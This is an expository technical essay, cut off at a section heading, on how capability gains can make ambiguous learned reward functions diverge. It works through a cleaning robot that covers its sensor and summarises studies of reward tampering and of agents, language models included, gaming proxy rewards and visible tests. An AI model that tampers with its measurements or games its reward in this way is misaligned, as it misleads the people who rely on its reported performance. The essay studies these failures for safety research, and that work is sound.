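# Capability gain as a change in dynamics, and when it makes reward ambiguity matter

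## The argument, and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, chooses a sequence of actions to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Someone has to specify the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward the agent gets. This is easy for chess, where a win can earn one point. But nobody can write a good formula for courteous driving, so engineers often have a program infer the reward function from examples of good driving, or from people's judgements about which of two drives was better. Several reward functions usually fit such data equally well, which is called "reward ambiguity".

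The ambiguity is usually harmless because the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same behaviour. Some AI safety researchers argue that this stops being true when the agent becomes more capable. A new ability, especially the ability to interfere with the instruments that measure its performance, lets the agent reach situations that the training data never covered, where the reward functions can favour different behaviour.

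### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as a list of six items, (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ):

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A the set of actions open to the agent.
- τ, the transition dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s' after an action a in a state s. Only the present state and action count; how the agent got there makes no difference (this is the "Markov" part).
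- μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state.
- R, the reward function, assigns a number R(s, a, s') to each transition.
- γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid as its running example. The agent walks from cell to cell and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The state is the position of everything on the grid, the dynamics are the rules of pushing, and the reward at each moment is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the same formalism can describe an agent at work in the wider world if the state is taken to be that of the entire universe. The camera,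 counter or human rater that measures the agent's performance is then part of the state too, and the agent's actions can affect it.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + ⋯. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. It depends on both the reward function and the dynamics, so if the actions lead to different outcomes, the optimal policy may change even when the reward function stays the same.

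An agent's *effective* dynamics are the transitions it can bring about with the actions, skill and knowledge it has at the time. A capability gain is any change in the effective dynamics that adds to these transitions. It can happen while the dynamics of the world stay the same. When somebody learns to pick locks, for example, the town does not change, but they can now open doors they could not open before.

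Treating a gain in capability as a change in dynamics is a modelling choice with a drawback. In a textbook MDP, the optimal policy already exploits every transition the world allows, whether or not the agent knows about it. The earlier, less capable agent therefore has to be described as optimal in a world with fewer transitions. That seems a fair description of someone who doesn't know that locks can be picked, but it fits someone who simply plans badly less well, because bad planning may not look like good planning under any set of dynamics.

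### Why the data leave the reward function open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to a policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that more demonstrations cannot resolve the ambiguity between two reward functions that produce exactly the same expert behaviour. People's comparisons between trajectories likewise cannot distinguish two reward functions that lead to identical comparisons.

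Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the ambiguity to three causes. A reward function that assigns the same reward everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Rewards also have no natural unit, so an agent for which four states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 will behave just like one for which they are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard both of these as matters of representation. The third, more substantive cause is that two really different reward functions may lead to the same choices throughout a single environment.

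Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. x may be the only square with any reward, or another square, y, may carry a smaller reward, with the agent going through y whenever one of the shortest paths to x does. The observed policy fits both explanations. In a maze with different walls, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent heads for y, which rules out the first explanation.

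The walls of a maze are part of its transition dynamics, since they determine where a step to the left leads. Moving them changes the dynamics, so an ambiguity in the reward that had no consequences in the first maze has them in the second. This helps the observer in Amin and Singh's work, who may rearrange the maze and can learn more about what the agent is after by doing so. It is a problem for an engineer who settled on "only x matters" after watching the first maze and then put a robot with that reward function into the second.

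One could react by insisting on reward functions that are safe to confuse with each other everywhere. Amin and Singh call two reward functions "behaviorally equivalent" only if they have the same optimal policies for any set of actions, any dynamics and any discount rate. That is a very demanding standard, and for most purposes nobody needs it. Skalse and colleagues use a test that is relative to a purpose. Let R* be the true reward function and f(R*) the data it generates. Let g(R) be whatever the engineer wants to compute from a reward function, for instance an optimal policy in some environment. A learning algorithm that does its job ends up with some R' that would have generated the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for this purpose if, for all pairs of reward functions,

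f(R') = f(R*) implies g(R') = g(R*).

Ambiguity passes the test if every reward function compatible with the data gives the same result in the use at hand. R' can be the wrong reward function, as long as the error doesn't change the result. When the result is behaviour and the compatible reward functions have different optimal policies, the ambiguity fails the test and is *policy-relevant*.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh, describes an extreme case in which reward ambiguity is harmless. An agent that faces the same task again and again can copy the one demonstration it has seen and never make a mistake, even though it never learns the human's reward function.

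The environment is part of g, though this is not obvious from the formula. Computing the best policy for the training environment is therefore a different use from computing the best policy for another environment, and the same data can be enough for one but not the other. Skalse and colleagues warn that their comparison of data sources and uses assumes a fixed environment, and they prove a theorem about how little the data may determine once the dynamics differ.

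### Outcome reward and signal reward

Suppose a health insurer pays its customers to walk and counts their steps with a wristband. Two reward functions could describe what a customer wants. The outcome reward depends on the state of the world the insurer cares about (how much the customer walks), and the signal reward depends on the measurement of that state (the number on the wristband). If a customer knows no way to change the count except by walking, the two rewards are always equal, so even a complete record of the customer's behaviour would fit both.

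Then the customer notices that the band also counts when the dog wears it. A customer who wants the exercise keeps walking, but one who wants the payout may put the band on the dog instead. Doing so is a *tampering action*, meaning one that changes the measurement without producing the outcome the measurement is supposed to track.

In MDP terms, "the count rises by 5,000 and the customer walks nowhere" used to be an unreachable transition, meaning that no available behaviour could produce it from the starting states. Data gathered in that period carry no information about its reward. Unlike in the maze, where the disagreement was about a square the agent could visit all along, the two reward functions here disagree only on transitions that were out of reach. Even a complete record of the customer's rewards would not have distinguished them.

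Everitt and colleagues similarly distinguish intended rewards, which encourage completion of the intended task, from observed rewards, which the agent actually receives. They also distinguish two ways an agent can break the link between them. It can alter the program that computes the reward or, as in the dog example, the information that reaches the program.

### The four steps

With these terms in place the argument is short.

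1. The training data fit several reward functions: the one the designer has in mind and at least one other.
2. Under the effective dynamics of training, these reward functions have the same optimal policies. Nothing the agent could do at that time would have made the difference between them matter.
3. A capability gain adds transitions on which the reward functions disagree, and the disagreement is large enough to give them different optimal policies.
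4. An agent that optimises one of the unintended reward functions may now act against the designer's intention, although it behaved well before and its reward function is still the same.

In the notation of the compatibility test, τ₁ is the effective dynamics before the gain and τ₂ is the effective dynamics after it. The ambiguity is harmless for finding the best policy under τ₁ but policy-relevant for finding the best policy under τ₂, even though the data have not changed.

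Each step can fail. Designers may have data rich enough to exclude the signal reward, for instance because the counter sometimes broke during training and the demonstrator kept walking anyway. A new transition may also take too much effort to matter. If getting the band onto the dog is harder than the walk, both kinds of customer keep walking, and the difference between the reward functions doesn't affect behaviour. Step 4 uses "may" because several reward functions fit, and the agent could have ended up with the intended one. Ambiguity alone doesn't make the bad candidate more likely than the good one; that requires some further fact about how the agent learns.

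Optimising a reward function can mean two things. In the plainest case, engineers infer a reward function from data, write it into a machine, and have the machine maximise it. In the other, the training process itself shapes the agent, and "its reward function" is shorthand for whatever the trained system turns out to pursue, which nobody wrote down and which may not be coherent enough to count as one. The four steps can be applied to either case, but the mathematics of reward learning applies directly only to the first. The question of whether a trained system pursues the objective that its training rewarded is usually called inner alignment. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of the programme to which the compatibility test belongs, explicitly leaves this question out, and so do Everitt and colleagues in their work on tampering. Both bodies of theory therefore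 assume a good part of step 4.

### Where the argument comes from

No single text appears to state all four steps of the argument. They are spread across two literatures that developed mostly separately, and some informal writing.

The ambiguity comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They called the size of this set "degeneracy" and proposed rules of thumb for choosing one member, such as preferring the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Satisfying such a rule is not evidence that the chosen reward function is the right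 one, and the choice begins to matter when someone wants to use the learned reward in new settings.

Tampering has a separate history. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and pressed it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable reinforcement learner, would find ways to control its own reward channel. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau formalised the idea as a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, which three of their four types of agent would use. Everitt and colleagues later linked tampering to capability. They think current agents mostly lack the means for serious tampering, and that the problem should become more common as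 agents improve. But these writers generally assume that the agent optimises what it observes, and don't consider whether the training data could have left that undetermined.

A few texts come close to joining the two. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports that some reward functions learned in small grid worlds computed something odd that happened to match the true reward. If the grid also contained an object that removed every goal when the agent reached it, the learned reward function would send the agent straight to that object, for a true return of zero. In this thought experiment, a new transition exposes an old ambiguity, but the transition comes from a redesigned grid, not from a more skilful agent. The closest text to the full argument is Arbital's informal *Context disaster*. It describes an AI whose utility function has been adjusted by a learning algorithm until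 its behaviour looks right over the options it considers early on, and whose behaviour goes wrong when greater intelligence or more resources widen its options. This roughly matches steps 3 and 4. But the description concerns a single utility function, not several that fit the same data equally well, so it lacks step 1 and doesn't explain which ambiguities would start to matter after the change.

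The evidence is uneven across the steps. For the first three, theorems can establish which reward functions a kind of data leaves open, and which of the differences between them become policy-relevant when the dynamics change. Formal models of agents take an agent's objective as given and derive whether it would use a tampering action, so they bear on step 3 and on the conditional part of step 4 (*if* the agent optimises the signal, then it tampers). Experiments with small learning agents can test what these models assume, by showing which of the compatible reward functions an agent's behaviour follows once a tampering action is available. Records of language models bear on step 4 in systems that people use, but transcripts do not show what reward function, if any, such a system optimises.

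## A worked example: a cleaning robot that learns to cover its sensor

A cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess might close its eyes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used that example to show how an agent can collect reward without doing its task. With one room and one sensor, the case is small enough to work out every number by hand.

### The room during training

The room gets dirty at the start of every step. The robot can then clean, which subtracts 0.2 from its reward and makes the room clean for that step, or wait, which has no penalty and leaves the room dirty. A sensor on the wall shows "clean" or "dirty" at the end of the step, and for now it is always right. The discount rate γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ⋯ = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

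Outcome reward is 1 for each step that ends with a clean room, and signal reward is 1 for each step that ends with a reading of "clean". The penalty for cleaning is subtracted from both.

A robot that always cleans earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. One that always waits earns 0, and one that cleans every other step, starting with the first, earns 0.8/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.2. Each policy's total is the same under both reward functions, because the sensor reads "clean" exactly when the room is clean. As with the insurer's wristband, no amount of training data can distinguish the two functions.

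### Adding the cover

Now the robot gets an arm that can hang a cloth over the sensor. Hanging the cloth takes one step, in which the robot does no cleaning, and carries a penalty of 0.05. From that step on, the sensor reports "clean" whatever the room looks like.

| Sequence of actions | Outcome reward | Signal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean at every step | 8 | 8 |
| Wait at every step | 0 | 0 |
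| Cover once, then wait | −0.05 | 9.95 |
| Cover once, then clean | 7.15 | 8.15 |

Under signal reward, covering the sensor and then waiting gives a "clean" reading at every step, including the first, for a return of 10 − 0.05 = 9.95. Under outcome reward, the same behaviour returns −0.05. In the last row, the robot skips one cleaning and then carries on as before, so its outcome return is −0.05 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.15. The robot should therefore still clean at every step under outcome reward, but under signal reward it should cover the sensor at once and never clean again.

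The robot's gain from covering the sensor is the effort it saves, 0.2 per step. This saving is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 over time, so under signal reward, covering increases the robot's total reward if the penalty for covering is below 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the saving would be worth only 0.4, and the robot would not cover the sensor if the penalty were 1.

The two columns differ by the discounted number of steps on which the room is dirty and the reading is "clean". That is 10 when the robot covers and waits, and 1 when it covers and goes back to cleaning. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, proves a similar accounting identity for a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor counts the cells that don't look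 dirty. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's count, the robot covered two patches and took nothing to the bin. It scored 23 out of a possible 24 on that count and zero on the true objective.

This result comes from one robot trained on one layout, but it shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the trick without any hint. It isn't a case of capability gain, though, because Osei's robot had the rug from the start of training, so the two rewards never agreed on all the policies available to it. The designer's reward function was wrong from the start, and the training data could have exposed the mistake, whereas in the cloth example the mistake can't be detected until the robot has the arm.

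### Reward functions in between

Outcome reward and signal reward are the two ends of a range. Let λ be the weight on the signal:

R_λ = (1 − λ) × outcome reward + λ × signal reward.

The two ends agree on everything in training, so every mixture agrees with them, and the training data fit every λ from 0 to 1 equally well.

Always cleaning is worth 8 under each mixture. Covering the sensor and then waiting earns λ per step, or 10λ − 0.05 in total, which exceeds 8 only if λ is above 0.805. (Covering and then returning to cleaning is worth λ + 7.15, which is below 8 for every λ up to that threshold.) So with the new arm, the ambiguity affects the optimal policy for only some of the candidate reward functions. If the designer ends up with λ = 0.5, the robot keeps cleaning even though its reward function is wrong.

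λ is simply what the reward function pays for a step on which the room is dirty and the reading is "clean". No such step occurs in training, so nothing in the data keeps the payment between 0 and 1 either. A reward function that charges 5 for a false reading fits the data just as well, and so does one that pays 3.

How likely λ is to be high depends on how the engineers learn the reward function, so 0.805 does not mean that four designers in five are safe. If the engineers train a model whose only input is the sensor reading, the model can represent only λ = 1.

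The threshold also depends on how much effort cleaning takes. If the effort penalty for cleaning were 0.5 instead of 0.2, always cleaning would be worth only 5, and the robot would cover the sensor for any λ above 0.505.

### One action set, two sets of transitions

So far, we have treated covering the sensor as a new action, which changes both the action set A and the dynamics τ of the MDP. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) uses a series of MDPs like this, each with all the actions of the previous one and some new ones. Adding an action makes it awkward to compare reward functions, because a reward function from training would not be defined for "cover".

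Alternatively, we can give the robot all three actions from the beginning and make "cover" have the same effect as "wait" during training, like a button that isn't connected to an arm yet. The state records whether the room is clean and whether the cloth is on the sensor.

| Action | Result in training (τ₁) | Result after the gain (τ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| clean | room clean, sensor as before | room clean, sensor as before |
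| wait | room dirty, sensor as before | room dirty, sensor as before |
| cover | room dirty, sensor as before | room dirty, cloth on the sensor |

Only the result of "cover" differs. Both reward functions are the same before and after, and one can write them down once for all transitions:

outcome: R(s, a, s') = 1 if the room is clean in s', otherwise 0, minus the cost of a

signal: R(s, a, s') = 1 if the reading is "clean" in s', otherwise 0, minus the cost of a

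The action penalties are 0.2 for "clean", 0 for "wait" and 0.05 for "cover". During training, "cover" incurs its penalty and has no effect, so no optimal policy uses it. The two formulas differ only on transitions into the state "room dirty, cloth on the sensor", which are unreachable under τ₁.

Any new action can be rewritten this way if its stand-in in training is no better than what the agent could already do. If the unconnected button had cleaned the room for 0.05, the best policy in training would have been different. The modeller also has to list the action and the states it leads to in advance, so the rewriting can help analyse a gain that somebody has already thought of, but it doesn't help a designer foresee one.

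### When the old behaviour stays optimal

The same comparison works for any MDP. Let π be a policy that was optimal in training. V_π(s) is its expected return from state s under the new dynamics, and V*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can get from s under the new dynamics. Then π is still optimal if and only if, at every state s that π visits and for every action a,

E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')] ≤ V_π(s),

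where the expectation is over the next states s' that τ₂ makes possible. The left side is the value of doing a now and then making the best use of all the options, new ones included. If it is nowhere larger than the right side, no departure from the old behaviour pays. If it is larger at some state that π visits, an agent can do better by following π up to that state and then departing from it.

A robot that always cleans never has the cloth on its sensor, and its policy is worth 8 from every state it visits. Under outcome reward, the best continuation after covering is to clean, so the left side for "cover" is 7.15. This is below 8, so the old behaviour passes. Under signal reward, the left side is 9.95, so the old behaviour fails.

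A new action can be an improvement even if using it once and then returning to the old routine is not. Suppose using the cloth carries a penalty of 1. Under signal reward, covering the sensor and then going back to cleaning is worth 1 − 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is less than the 8 from always cleaning. But a robot that has covered its sensor has no reason to go back to cleaning, and covering followed by waiting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Checking only a single use followed by the old routine would miss this improvement for any penalty between 0.2 and 2.

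Skalse and colleagues, in their work on partial identifiability, use an inequality of the same form to characterise when two reward functions share their optimal policies. They also note that an optimal policy's trajectories leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the policy never visits. The exception is that the reward for leaving the visited states may have to offset whatever lies beyond them, since otherwise the agent would have left. A capability gain opens exits that did not exist in training, and the training data does not require the reward for taking those exits to offset what lies beyond them.

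### Which gains in ability fit the description

An arm that can reach the sensor is the cleanest fit. It takes the robot to states that were out of reach before.

A faster route to states the robot could already reach is also a change in dynamics that can make reward ambiguity matter, but the ambiguity is milder. Suppose the robot could always cover the sensor, but has to walk three steps to reach it and can't clean while walking. Under signal reward the trip is worth 0.9³ × 9.95, about 7.25, so even a robot with λ = 1 prefers to clean. If better wheels cut the walk to two steps, the trip is worth 0.9² × 9.95, about 8.06, and the robot covers the sensor. The change has to be in time or in something else that the state records, such as battery charge. If only the penalty of 0.05 changed, that would be a change in the reward function, not the dynamics. In this example, the two reward functions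 had the same best policy in training but ranked some other policies differently. Demonstrations of good cleaning would not have revealed the difference, but it would have shown up if an owner had compared a film of the robot covering the sensor and then waiting with a film of it just waiting.

Better planning or knowledge, with the same body and actions, is the hardest case to describe as a change in dynamics, though most people would call it a gain in capability. Everitt and colleagues, for example, count better planning and better prediction in novel environments as such gains. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a category of reward hacking in which agents discover glitches and omissions already in their environment.

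In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed reward functions across four simulated environments and trained agents on them, varying several kinds of ability separately. Rounding a car's acceleration less coarsely gave the agent new actions, which fits the change-of-dynamics description well. More frequent testing in a simulated epidemic gave the agent better observations, a change that can't be represented in an MDP where the agent already sees the whole state. Mostly, though, they changed the size of the agent's neural network, which alters neither the actions nor the world.

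In one of their traffic simulations, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. Its reward is the average velocity of all the cars, although the designers care about commuting time. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Agents with large networks stopped on the ramp and never merged, which kept the average high because most of the cars were already on the highway. Agents of both sizes could brake from the start, but only those with large networks found this policy. True reward fell as ability increased for five of the nine flawed rewards, and for four of these the fall was sudden. The experiment shows that behaviour can change abruptly when only the search for policies improves. It doesn't show ambiguous data producing a wrong reward, because these rewards were wrong by design. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026)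 reports a similar threshold for language models in a coding environment, where visible hacking appears only above a certain scale.

A gain in ability can also make the problem smaller. If the robot gets better at cleaning and the penalty for it falls from 0.2 to 0.004, always cleaning is worth 9.96, which is more than covering the sensor is worth even under pure signal reward. *SpecBench* (2026) may show the same effect. It compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests, and the gap is smaller for stronger models, though it doesn't vanish. The weaker models' gap may come partly from inability to write the software, so it isn't a pure measure of how tempting the shortcut is. Whether the robot cleans or covers its sensor depends on how much the gain improves each option, not on greater ability alone.

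### Has anything in the world changed?

Suppose the robot always had the arm and the cloth, and one day discovers that it can use them to cover the sensor. The room, the cloth and the sensor have not changed. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the transition function is constant over time, because the laws of physics are. One could therefore object that calling this a change in dynamics is misleading, since only the set of policies the robot can find has grown.

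The objection is correct about the world, but the argument doesn't need the world to change. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions "hackable" if they rank some two policies in opposite ways, and defines this relative to a set of policies as well as an environment. So one can keep τ₂ throughout and expand the set of policies instead, starting with those that never cover the sensor. Each policy in that starting set has the same return under outcome reward as under signal reward. On the full set, the two rewards rank "always clean" and "cover, then wait" in opposite ways. A policy that never covers the sensor has the same return under τ₁ as under τ₂, so for this robot, treating the capability gain as a change in dynamics or as a larger set of policies leads to the same verdict.

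*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes further and builds its theory on a fixed environment. Its capable agent differs from a harmless one only in knowing how the environment works. It defines the "attainability" of an outcome as the highest probability with which an agent with this knowledge can bring it about. By that definition, a false "clean" reading was fully attainable before the robot knew it was possible. The paper proves that an agent of this kind ends in catastrophe unless its reward function carries a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants. The theorem rests on strong assumptions, such as that the reward of one outcome indicates nothing about the reward of another, but it does not assume that the world changes.

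We can also describe the change as one in the agent's beliefs. The ignorant robot believes that the button does nothing, so its model of the world is τ₁, while the true model is τ₂. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two transition models "exploitable" if, under one fixed reward function, some policy is better than another in one model and worse in the other. Under signal reward, τ₁ and τ₂ are exploitable because they put cleaning and covering in opposite orders. The paper proves that on any reasonably rich set of policies, practically every pair of different models is exploitable. The exceptions are pairs that give the same ranking of all policies and models under which every policy has the same value.

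That result makes the definition too sensitive for our purpose. Consider a policy of covering the sensor whenever it is bare and cleaning whenever it is covered. Under outcome reward, the ignorant robot's model predicts that this policy will press a dead button forever and return −0.5, which is worse than always waiting. The policy's true return is 7.15, and the true return from waiting is 0. The ranking therefore flips even under the intended reward, although cleaning is still the best policy. The optimality test ignores such reversals between policies that nobody would choose. The paper also offers a graded version, in which a reversal counts only if it exceeds some size ε under both models, and gives a planning horizon within which no such reversal can occur. But when two models predict completely different results for an action, as they do here, that horizon is only 1 + ε steps for rewards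 between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, which corresponds to a horizon of 10, the guarantee rules out only reversals larger than 9, and no policy can have a return above 10.

An undiscovered action differs from an impossible one in two ways. The first is that an undiscovered action can still get into the data. A robot that has an arm and explores at random will eventually drop the cloth over the sensor by accident, which a robot without an arm can't do. A record of the reward on that step would distinguish outcome reward from signal reward. So would demonstrations by an owner who could have covered the sensor but cleaned instead. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) has a grid-world case of this kind, where teaching in one layout determines the reward for both layouts but teaching in the other does not.

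The other respect concerns agents that know everything but plan badly. Suppose the cloth's price is 1 and the robot knows exactly what the button does, but adds up rewards only for the next h steps. It then expects covering the sensor to save 2 × (1 − 0.9^h). With h = 6 the saving is 0.94, less than the price, so the robot cleans. With h = 7 it is 1.04, and under signal reward the robot covers the sensor. The argument requires holding the dynamics fixed while comparing reward functions, but the dynamics under which the six-step robot would count as a perfect planner depend on the reward function. At a price of 1, it acts like a perfect planner in a world where the button does nothing. At a price of 0.5, it would cover the sensor, so the button would have to work in that world.

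A gain in planning is therefore better described as a change in the set of policies the agent finds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes how far a class of policies could exploit a flawed score from what a particular algorithm will find, which also depends on its search procedure and budget. Theorems about changed dynamics apply directly to the robot with a new arm or better wheels, and also to a robot that was ignorant of one particular transition, if its false model is used as τ₁. They do not automatically apply to a robot that has only learned to look further ahead.

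## Mathematical results: which ambiguities stay harmless when the dynamics change

How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of data. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible given demonstrations, comparisons and several other data sources. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) then measured how far apart the remaining candidates can be. Both papers assume finitely many states and unlimited data, so collecting more data of the same kind would not reduce the ambiguity they describe.

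### What a demonstrator's mistakes reveal

A demonstrator who always cleans shows that cleaning is best, but not by how much. Occasional mistakes reveal more about the size of the difference, provided that the demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

The Boltzmann-rational model of behaviour makes this exact. An action's "shortfall" is how far its value lies below that of the best action in the same state, assuming perfect choices afterwards. The demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × shortfall), where β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. In the cleaning room, always cleaning is worth 8, and waiting one step before cleaning is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so waiting has a shortfall of 0.8. Pressing the button that isn't connected to an arm yet has a shortfall of 0.85, because it also carries a penalty of 0.05. With β = 5, the demonstrator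 cleans on 96.8% of steps, waits on 1.8% and presses the button on 1.4%. An observer who knows β can calculate the shortfalls from these frequencies. For example, cleaning is about 55 times as common as waiting, so the shortfall of waiting is ln(55)/5 ≈ 0.8.

The other standard model, maximum causal entropy, describes a demonstrator that maximises total reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Unlike the demonstrator in the first model, this one accounts for its own future randomness when it values an action.

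For both models, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same noisy policy exactly when some combination of potential shaping and S'-redistribution turns one into the other (their Theorems 45 and 46). Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps, and S'-redistribution moves it between the possible results of an action. Neither change affects which of two policies has the higher expected return, so any reward function compatible with the complete policy ranks all policies correctly in the training environment.

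This is a strong guarantee, but it requires the demonstrator to behave exactly as the model assumes. If the engineer believes β is 10 when it is 5, the inferred shortfall of waiting is 0.4 and all the rewards come out at half their true size, which changes no ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that if the engineer wants the full ranking, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β but no other error. If only the best policy matters, the demonstrator only has to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Errors about the dynamics are worse. If the engineer is even slightly wrong about what the demonstrator's actions lead to, there is no environment in which the learned reward is sure to recommend the right behaviour.

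The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the demonstrator acted. In other environments, the result depends on which of the two changes separates the learned reward from the true one.

### Potential shaping and scaling

Potential shaping starts from a function Φ that assigns a number, called the potential, to each state. The new reward function is

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

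In the cleaning room, let Φ be −10 if the room was clean at the end of the last step and 0 if it was dirty. With γ = 0.9, the robot loses an extra 9 for turning a dirty room into a clean one, and gains an extra 1 for keeping it clean and 10 for letting it get dirty again. A robot that starts in a dirty room and always cleans still has a total of 8, even though the new reward seems to penalize cleaning. It loses an extra 9 on the first step, then gains an extra 1 on every later step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + ⋯ = 9. A robot that cleans every other step loses an extra 9 each time it cleans and gains an extra 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the time of cleaning, so its total doesn't change either.

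The cancellation works for any Φ. Each state's potential enters the sum once when the agent arrives and again, with the opposite sign, when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only the starting state's potential remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the same amount is subtracted from every policy's return.

The shaping terms cancel along each trajectory separately, so the result doesn't depend on transition probabilities. Potential shaping therefore stays harmless however the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell with proving in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies of every MDP. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also harmless under any dynamics, since it multiplies every return by that number.

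The discount rate does have to stay the same. If the robot with the strange reward function starts to discount at γ = 0.5, the loss of 9 is unchanged, but the later gains of 1 are worth only 0.5 + 0.25 + ⋯ = 1. Always cleaning is now worth 1.6 − 8 = −6.4, so the robot's best policy is to leave the room dirty, even though cleaning is still best under the true reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that no data source that cannot rule out potential shaping can guarantee the right behaviour at a different discount rate, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens.

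Some changes other than shaping and scaling are also safe under all dynamics. Skalse and Abate show that only shaping and scaling preserve preferences between all conceivable probability distributions over trajectories from a given start, but policies can't produce all such distributions. For example, suppose two reward functions give reward only for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to another, and the second gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. No shaping or scaling turns one into the other. Yet under any fixed dynamics, the action has a positive average reward under each function, so both rank policies by how often and how early they take it. Skalse and Abate leave open what the complete list of safe changes is.

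### Changes that depend on the old dynamics

Suppose an action leads to x or y with equal chance. One reward function assigns 1 to both outcomes, and another assigns 11 to x and −9 to y. Both average 1, and expected return depends only on averages, so every policy in this environment has the same value under both functions. If y becomes 90% likely, the first function still averages 1, but the second averages 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 9 = −7. An agent that could instead do something worth 0 should take the action under the first reward function and avoid it under the second.

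S'-redistribution is any change of this kind, namely one that alters the rewards of the possible next states but keeps

E[R(s, a, s')], with s' drawn from τ(s, a),

the same for every state and action. The dynamics are part of the definition, so a redistribution that is neutral under τ₁ generally isn't neutral under τ₂.

A next state with probability zero has no weight in the average over next states, so its reward can be anything. Free rewards on *impossible* transitions are therefore a special case of S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues distinguish these from *unreachable* transitions, which are possible but begin in a state the agent can't reach from the start. Rewards on unreachable transitions can affect the agent's policy in those states, but the agent never visits them, so a record of its behavior, however long, leaves these rewards free as well.

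Data from a perfect demonstrator leave even more open. An optimality-preserving change keeps the best actions in each state and may alter everything else. To construct one, choose any new value Ψ(s) for each state and then choose rewards R₂ such that

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were best before. The other actions may fall short by a hair or by a million. Apart from trivially small environments, such data cannot fix the ranking of all policies.

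For example, the effort penalty for cleaning could be 0.9 instead of 0.2. Cleaning would still earn 0.1 per step and waiting 0, so a perfect demonstrator would clean in both cases. Suppose the robot's brush then wears out and cleaning works only half the time. With the true penalty, cleaning earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average and is still worth doing. With a penalty of 0.9 it earns −0.4, so a robot that had learned this reward function would stop cleaning. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would have exposed the error, because with a penalty of 0.9 waiting would have a shortfall of 0.1 instead of 0.8 and would be much more common.

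The ambiguities sort as follows, if the discount rate stays the same.

| Change to the reward function | Under the training dynamics | Under other dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | same ranking of policies | same ranking of policies |
| Potential shaping | same ranking of policies | same ranking of policies |
| S'-redistribution | same ranking of policies | best policy may change |
| New rewards on unreachable transitions | same ranking of policies | best policy may change if the agent can now reach them |
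| Other optimality-preserving changes | same best policies | best policy may change |

### Shaped rewards with the old dynamics built in

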